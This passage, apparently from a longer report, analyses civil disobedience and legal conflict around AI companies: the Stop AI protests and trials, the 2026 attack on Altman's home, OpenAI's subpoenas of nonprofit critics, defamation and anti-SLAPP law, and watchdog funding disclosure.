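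Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that these limits exclude too much. People who hid fugitive slaves acted in secret and tried to avoid punishment, yet few people now think they were wrong. Delmas calls such acts uncivil disobedience and holds that ordinary moral duties, such as helping people in peril, can justify and sometimes even require them. Because the burglars hid, the 1971 burglary of the FBI office falls outside Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, but it counts as uncivil disobedience under Delmas's. She still expects lawbreakers to respect other people's interests, including their lives and bodily safety, so her argument does not justify attacking an executive's home.

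Delmas's duty to help might extend to stopping AI development if that development puts everyone in peril, but the case is less clear than it was for rescuing fugitive slaves. Rescuers knew who was in danger and could see that hiding them worked. A protester at an AI company is much less certain who is in danger and whether protest will help.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to campaign for a halt to development of the most advanced AI. It organises protests, petitions and meetings with lawmakers. Under its protest code, participants accept responsibility for obeying local and national laws and agree to cooperate with the police. The group counts damage to property as violence.

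According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), former PauseAI supporters Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow, and founded Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), "I kicked them out." Stop AI demands a permanent, international ban rather than a pause.

On Saturday 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. They refused to move, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

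One of them, a retired teacher called Wynd Kaufmyn, was the first Stop AI protester to stand trial in San Francisco. In 2026 a jury convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quotes her lawyer as saying that the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could settle her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. She surrendered in August.

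Kaufmyn's conduct fits Rawls's definition closely, since she acted openly, hurt nobody and served her sentence. Contesting the charges does not change that, because defending oneself in open court also shows respect for the law. Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement, asks the same of its members in *The Rebel Agreement* (2019), which commits them to nonviolence and to not hiding from the legal consequences.

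Supporters of both lawful and unlawful protest gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that more than 100 people took part. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September. Daniel Kokotajlo spoke at the first rally, which called for an end to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the doors. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that police arrested four people at the request of the building's owner and released them with citations. Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) identifies one of them as Reichstadter, although Stop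 AI had said in April that it removed him in 2025.

Some protesters pressured a company without blocking anyone. Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Reichstadter had held one there in 2025 and gave up after 30 days without a response from chief executive Dario Amodei.

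### The necessity defence

Before her trial, Kaufmyn said her lawyer would argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm (Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*). In California, a defendant must prove that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also prove that she reasonably believed the act was necessary and that she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

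A member of the defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre in November 2025, but the court quashed it in December. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for Kaufmyn. According to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, David Krueger, an AI professor who supports her, said afterwards that the jury had rejected the necessity defence. The prosecutors' announcement and CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* don't mention that defence, so it is unclear what the judge told the jury about it.

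Even a jury that shared all of Kaufmyn's fears could have convicted her, because the police had offered her a lawful place to protest a few feet away and padlocking one office door on a Saturday was unlikely to interrupt the training of any model. U.S. federal courts are stricter. In United States v. Schoon (1991), a federal appeals court held that necessity can never excuse people who break one law to protest against a different policy, partly because they can always ask Congress to change that policy. The ruling does not bind California's state courts.

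Juries sometimes take a different view. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had climbed and painted the chimney of the Kingsnorth coal power station, after the climate scientist James Hansen testified for them. They argued that they had a lawful excuse for the damage because they were protecting other property from climate change. Such verdicts set no precedent. Kingsnorth was also already emitting the carbon dioxide the activists objected to, whereas Russell could testify only about a danger from AI systems that did not yet exist.

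### Does AI risk justify breaking the law?

Anyone who thinks breaking the law in protest is justified has to argue that the risk is grave enough, that lawful means have failed, that breaking the law is likely to help, and that others could safely do so for the same reasons.

The claim about the size of the risk is the easiest to defend, because a danger can be grave without being likely, and the companies never asked the public to accept this one. The objection is that specialists' estimates differ widely and mostly concern future models. Rawls wanted the injustice to be clear to fellow citizens, and a danger that experts dispute is not clear in that sense, however grave. But if citizens had to wait for experts to agree, they might act too late to prevent a new danger.

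In February 2025 protesters could argue that lawful means had failed, because Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the previous year and no American state had a law on frontier safety. By the end of 2026 California and New York had passed such laws and California had sued OpenAI. None of this stopped the race to build more capable systems, but it showed that opponents could still make their case by lawful means, even if they had not won. Stop AI can answer that politics is too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away, but that argument depends on the forecast being right. Kaufmyn herself told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning from company executives to the city's legislators, who "need to stop those companies".

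The case for a blockade is weakest on its likely effect. Engineers locked out of an office can work from home, and the chips keep running, so a blockade has to work through publicity and politics. Even when everyone's life is at stake, a tiny chance of success isn't enough to justify a blockade, because it could also backfire. If a blockade had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people, it would save eight lives on average. But if it also had a 1.1-in-a-billion chance of causing those deaths, perhaps by discrediting the people who want regulation, the net result would be 0.8 more deaths on average. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to know which is larger. Amnesty International's *Civil Disobedience Risk Assessment Form* (2024) asks organisers questions that are easier to answer, such as which earlier steps they have taken with the target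 and why they expect the act to influence it.

Others could justify breaking the law in the same way. Opponents of abortion who blockade clinics believe they are saving lives, and someone who thinks AI will soon cure cancer could block the door of a regulator who delays it. This is a strong objection to the necessity defence, which would excuse all of them if sincerity were enough. It is a weaker objection to Kaufmyn's decision to break the law and go to jail, because anyone else could also break the law if they accepted jail, though this would still burden the people they obstruct.

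A protester who reasons only from the size of the danger also has no reason to stop at padlocking a door. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a piece hostile to the movement, reports that Kirchner thought almost any action was justified because he believed OpenAI would kill everyone on earth. Nonviolence needs its own justification, such as the rights of the people who would be hurt.

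### How disruption affects public support

No published trial seems to have tested protests against AI companies, so the evidence comes from other movements. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments, published in 2020, in which people learned about protests over causes such as animal rights and abortion. Some protests were moderate, and others used tactics such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six, people supported the movement less when it used the more extreme tactics, and in five they also became less favourable to its cause. The experiments measured immediate reactions, which may fade, and not whether disruption wins concessions from companies or governments.

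Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. To isolate the effect of violence, he used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, because rain kept people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that the violent protests that month moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points and probably decided that year's election. Nonviolent protests were most effective when the police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. Protesters at OpenAI who have their chains cut and receive a citation are unlikely to attract the same sympathy.

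Stop AI's members liked to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works* by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, according to *You can't trust violence*, an essay that opposes attacks on AI companies. The book compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and finds that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded and 26 percent of the violent ones did. Those campaigns sought to overthrow governments, end occupations or win independence, and the violent ones may have failed more often partly because people turn to violence where success is already unlikely. The figures are a reasonable argument against violence but provide little evidence on whether a sit-in works better than a petition.

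Disruption may still help moderate groups. In two experiments published in 2022, with 2,772 participants, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiments because it had no comparison group that missed the news.

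PauseAI might therefore gain from Stop AI's blockades, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart. Their names are similar, and reporters often cover them together. PauseAI also claims that most people already agree that advanced AI development should pause. If that is right, it needs those people to act more than it needs attention, and tactics that put them off would hurt it more than the attention would help.

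### Threats and attacks

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place. Goldman reports that callers had told the police Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices to "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another Stop AI leader, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April. City Journal credited Stop AI with publicising his disappearance and alerting the police, though it accused the movement of providing a moral justification for violence.

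The most serious attack came at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, they say, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured. Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) reports that the state charged him with trying to kill Altman and a security guard, and that federal prosecutors added firearm and explosives charges. Court papers describe a document he was carrying that discussed "our impending extinction".

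The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he had a list of AI executives' names and addresses, and that his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June the police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, and thought she might be a co-conspirator. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No verdict is known.

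Both campaign groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence, and that moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages as part of the usual process for banning a user, but stopped when the group realised they might be evidence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would.

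Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups critically, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when it never mentions violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. Two cases can't show how often frightening claims lead to violence, because a great many people have heard them without becoming violent. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", but the companies have used it too. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes his 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

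PauseAI argues that organised movements prevent violence by giving frightened people something peaceful to do and someone to urge restraint. This is plausible but untested, and in Moreno-Gama's case neither a warning nor a firm rule was enough. The groups' clearest contribution came when Stop AI reported Kirchner, one of its founders, because its members feared he was dangerous.

### An address, a home and a gate

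Suppose Ruth Tierney, the retired statistician, publishes the home address of an AI company's chief executive on her blog. The address may already be in public property records, and in the United States repeating a public record is often lawful. But California makes it a crime to post someone's personal information online to frighten them and get others to harass or injure them, if harassment or injury is likely to result. An address printed without comment would seldom prove that purpose, but the context can. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that posters naming doctors who performed abortions, some of which included addresses, were threats because three doctors had been murdered after similar posters appeared. Since April 2026, Ruth would have a hard time claiming she saw no danger. Readers would also learn nothing about the company's conduct from the address, and protesters can find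 the company's headquarters without it.

Whether Ruth can legally picket the executive's house depends on local rules. In Frisby v. Schultz (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a town's ban on picketing aimed at a single home because the people inside cannot escape the message, but protesters could still march through the neighbourhood. Where no such ban exists, picketing quietly on the pavement for one afternoon is probably lawful, but using a megaphone outside his bedroom window every night could be harassment. Ruth can argue that the executive made the decision she opposes, but his children and neighbours, who did not make it, would hear her too.

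Blocking a data centre's gate is usually an offence, either trespass or obstructing a road. It can be civil disobedience in Rawls's sense if the protesters act openly, let emergency vehicles through and wait for the police. Trapping people can bring more serious charges. In July 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted seven people of false imprisonment for a 2024 protest over Gaza that stopped traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, and deadlocked on a felony charge (ABC7 San Francisco's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters found guilty on lesser charges* (2026)). Scripps News' *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters* (2026) reports that their sentence was 30 days and a $1,000 fine. Cutting the site's power would be sabotage, and could make a hospital's records unavailable as well as stopping a training run.

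The reason for a blockade affects whether it is justified, but seldom what the protesters are charged with. People living beside xAI's turbines in Memphis object to pollution already in their air and can name the affected neighbourhoods, so their grievance is closer to the clear injustice Rawls had in mind than a forecast about superintelligence is. They could also appeal against the permit, and several groups did.

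## Subpoenas, defamation suits and disputes over funding

Watchdogs who have never blocked an entrance or copied company files can still run up large legal bills. A company may sue them over what they published, or send them a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Either side in an American lawsuit can subpoena outsiders, even those accused of nothing. Companies can also fairly ask critics who funds them and what evidence they have.

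### OpenAI's subpoenas of 2025

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018, and later sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit business. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid to buy the company. OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment. Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to help finance the bid, according to a court filing reported by Fortune (2025), so OpenAI had some reason to wonder who else was helping him. It subpoenaed Meta in June, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*. It also subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring.

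At least seven groups received subpoenas from OpenAI: the Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the consumer campaign Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which helps whistleblowers with legal costs (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*). Tyler Johnston, then the Midas Project's only employee, was in California on 19 August when his roommate texted that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal papers. Johnston received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the group. A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

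Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests OpenAI made to Encode. Six concerned Musk, Meta or the bid. The other three went much further:

- all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each gift
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents about SB 53, which Encode had helped to draft and the legislature was still debating

OpenAI asked the Midas Project for the names of its funders and for everything it held on OpenAI's governance. Johnston said that, in practice, this meant a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to. OpenAI asked LASST for its communications about two other California bills.

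Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon wrote that this "raises legitimate questions about what is going on", since Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He called subpoenas routine and said the word "all" in them is standard, and that the lawyers on each side then negotiate to narrow the requests. He also said the process server had called Calvin beforehand and that OpenAI never opposed SB 53. But the company had urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the law's main requirements.

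Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and with several of the groups, gave these reasons for finding the subpoenas abnormal. Encode was not a party to the case. It had submitted an amicus brief, in which an outsider advises the court on a legal question, and the brief included funding information. LASST, Ekō and the Midas Project had not filed briefs. All of these groups had criticised Musk publicly. Page called the effect a tax on criticism, because lawyers are expensive.

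OpenAI's requests about Musk were defensible, given his approach to Zuckerberg, but its request about SB 53 was not, because Encode's emails to lawmakers could show almost nothing about Musk that the narrower requests would have missed. OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. The journalist Timothy Lee thought the company might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. Ray Seilie, a litigator, pointed out that a company bent on harassment could have made Calvin testify under oath for a day. But Kwon defended the requests after reading the full list, so OpenAI can't put all the blame on its lawyers. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

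Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, so a $30,000 legal bill would have cost it at least 40 percent of its income. Johnston later looked for legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute. The group's sources were also at risk. The OpenAI Files, its collection of documented concerns about the company, drew partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Legal privilege generally would not cover those conversations, although journalists' protections may help in some states.

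As far as is known, no court had to decide whether the nonprofits must comply. Under the federal rules, someone outside the lawsuit can object to a subpoena in writing, and the party that sent it must then ask a judge to enforce it. Encode objected, and Calvin says that OpenAI never replied. Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for. A magistrate judge did limit related demands on 29 August, blocking further discovery into the bid and Meta's role for the time being, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). Field quotes a judge who that month reconsidered an earlier decision in OpenAI's favour after "having seen the scope" of what the company was attempting. By the time Kwon posted, the period for gathering evidence had closed.

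OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. Musk's case went to trial on 27 April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026), and by 22 May OpenAI had won, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). The jury ruled on Musk's claims against the company, not on whether he had backed its critics. OpenAI still accuses him of running a smear campaign through intermediaries, but its page on the dispute names none of the seven groups. The Midas Project kept publishing, and made its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex less than six months after the subpoenas. Any groups that decided to keep quiet would not appear in the record. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders were still uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation.

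### Defamation

No frontier developer is known to have sued a watchdog for defamation. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages a reputation, and companies can sue over it just as people can. "OpenAI is reckless" is an opinion because nobody could prove it true or false. But the US Supreme Court held in Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990) that adding "in my opinion" does not protect a speaker who implies a false fact. For example, writing "In my opinion, the chief executive is a liar" implies that the writer knows of a lie.

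Under New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) and later American cases, a public figure suing for defamation must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. A large AI company would probably count as a public figure in a dispute over its safety practices. Private individuals usually need to prove only carelessness, so a watchdog takes a bigger risk when it names a junior engineer than when it names the company.

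English law protects the speaker less than American law does. The company does not have to prove fault, and the speaker has to prove that what she wrote was substantially true. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a business must first show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The speaker can also rely on honest opinion, if she indicated the basis for it, or on a reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest. The loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs, which can exceed the damages. American courts will not enforce an English judgment that falls short of the First Amendment's protections, but it can still be enforced against a watchdog's property in England.

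Ruth Tierney, the retired statistician, can prove the statement on her blog that the system card gives no result for the promised test. If she adds that she thinks the company broke its promise, readers can see the facts behind her opinion and disagree. She cannot prove the factual claim that the company skipped the test. Claiming that the company hid the result would be worse, because that also alleges a motive.

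English judges distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. Ruth would have to prove only the meaning an ordinary reader would take from her post, but a headline can make that meaning more serious than her careful wording below it. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, for example, describes Johnston's subpoena and its demands but mentions no other threat. Repeating someone else's accusation generally counts as making it, so "the Midas Project alleges" is accurate attribution but not a complete defence.

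### Laws against suits meant to silence

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a suit that a company brings mainly to burden a critic with legal costs. More than thirty American states have anti-SLAPP laws that let defendants end such suits early. Under California's 1992 law, the defendant normally has 60 days to ask the court to strike the claim. If she shows that the claim arises from speech on a public issue, the company must show a reasonable prospect of winning. The exchange of evidence normally stops while the judge decides, and a successful defendant recovers her legal fees.

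In 2023 Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X alleged breach of contract and unlawful access to data, not defamation. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, relying partly on California's anti-SLAPP law, and wrote that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. A watchdog in a state without such a law might have had to pay for years of litigation to get the same result. There is no federal anti-SLAPP statute, and federal courts disagree about which parts of the state laws they must apply.

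These laws did little for the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed, because it had made no claim against them that a judge could strike out. They had to rely on the First Amendment and on the rules about subpoenas, which require the sender to avoid imposing an undue burden. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the NAACP's membership list because exposure would frighten members away. In 2010, a federal appeals court extended similar protection to a campaign's internal messages in a private lawsuit. Groups without lawyers may not know that they can object.

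The EU's Directive 2024/1069 gives defendants in civil cases comparable rights. Many people call it Daphne's Law after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. A court can dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the claimant has to show why the claim should continue. Judges can require the claimant to pay a deposit towards the defendant's costs. They can also make abusive claimants pay those costs and can impose penalties on them. If an American company brings an abusive suit in Texas against a monitor in Berlin, she can seek compensation in a German court, and German courts must refuse to enforce the Texan judgment.

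EU member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the anti-SLAPP Directive into national law. It covers only cases with a cross-border element, so protection in a purely German dispute depends on whether Germany chose to go further. The United Kingdom's anti-SLAPP provisions, from 2023, are limited to speech about economic crime, which would include allegations of investor fraud but not a complaint that a model was untested.

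### Who pays the watchdogs

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI sometimes pursued this question badly. It suspected a link to Musk because the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, but the elderly owners had taken that name from what the street used to be called. The question itself is reasonable, since readers want to know who pays a company's scientists and should ask the same about its critics.

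| Group | What it has disclosed about its funding |
|---|---|
| Midas Project | Under $75,000 in 2024; nothing from Musk |
| Encode | Nothing from Musk; funding information in its court brief |
| Ekō | Over 70 percent from small online donations; nothing from Musk |
| San Francisco Foundation | No financial or other relationship with Musk |
| Future of Life Institute | $10 million from Musk in 2015; a much larger cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, in 2021 |

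Most of these are the groups' own statements, and a denial that Musk funded them does not show who did. The Future of Life Institute is the only group in the table with a known financial link to Musk, which is probably why OpenAI named it in its requests to Encode.

O'Leary's question is stronger when asked about Anthropic than about Musk. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, also invested. The institute has ranked Anthropic first in its index of company safety practices, using outside reviewers and publishing its evidence. Stelling and colleagues also scored Anthropic's framework highest. Readers can check the evidence for either ranking without knowing who paid for the work, but those comparing the companies'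 grades should still know about Tallinn's investment.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a finding, but it doesn't by itself show whether the finding is true. Funding does matter on average, as a 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27 percent more likely to report favourable results than other studies. Donors can also influence which questions a group asks. The Midas Project has published findings against xAI, Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which is better evidence of its independence than any statement about its donors.

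A watchdog could answer most of the charge by publishing the name of every large donor with the amount and date, any stakes that its directors or main donors hold in AI companies, whether a donor commissioned a finding or saw it before publication, and which companies it examined. It does not need to name its sources or people who give $50. American charities already report most gifts of $5,000 or more to the tax authorities, though the public version can leave out the names. A similar threshold would therefore add little work. Some donors, especially those who work in the industry, will stop giving if the group names them. The group then has to decide whether to lose their money or keep their names private and accept the suspicion.

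### An accurate finding that a rival paid for

Suppose a rival laboratory secretly pays Ruth $20,000 to examine one company's system card, and she finds that a test is missing. The test is missing no matter who paid her, so the company should still have to explain the omission.

The payment could make her post misleading in another way. If four companies had each left out one promised test and the rival paid her to examine only one company, readers would wrongly conclude from her accurate finding that this company was unusually careless. She could correct this by examining all four, including the one that paid her, or by saying that she had examined only one and why.

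Short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls, openly have a similar conflict of interest. In 2020 Hindenburg Research accused the truck maker Nikola of deceiving investors, partly with a video of a truck that was rolling downhill without power. Hindenburg disclosed that it had bet against Nikola's shares. Nikola's founder attacked Hindenburg's motives, but the company later admitted that the truck had not been moving under its own power. A jury convicted the founder of fraud in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

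Ruth's evidence is as easy to check as the video was, so disclosing the payment would hurt her credibility somewhat but would not invalidate the finding. If she had relied on an anonymous insider instead, readers would have only her word that the source existed and had described the test correctly. A secret payment from a rival would then be a good reason to doubt her until someone independent confirmed the story.
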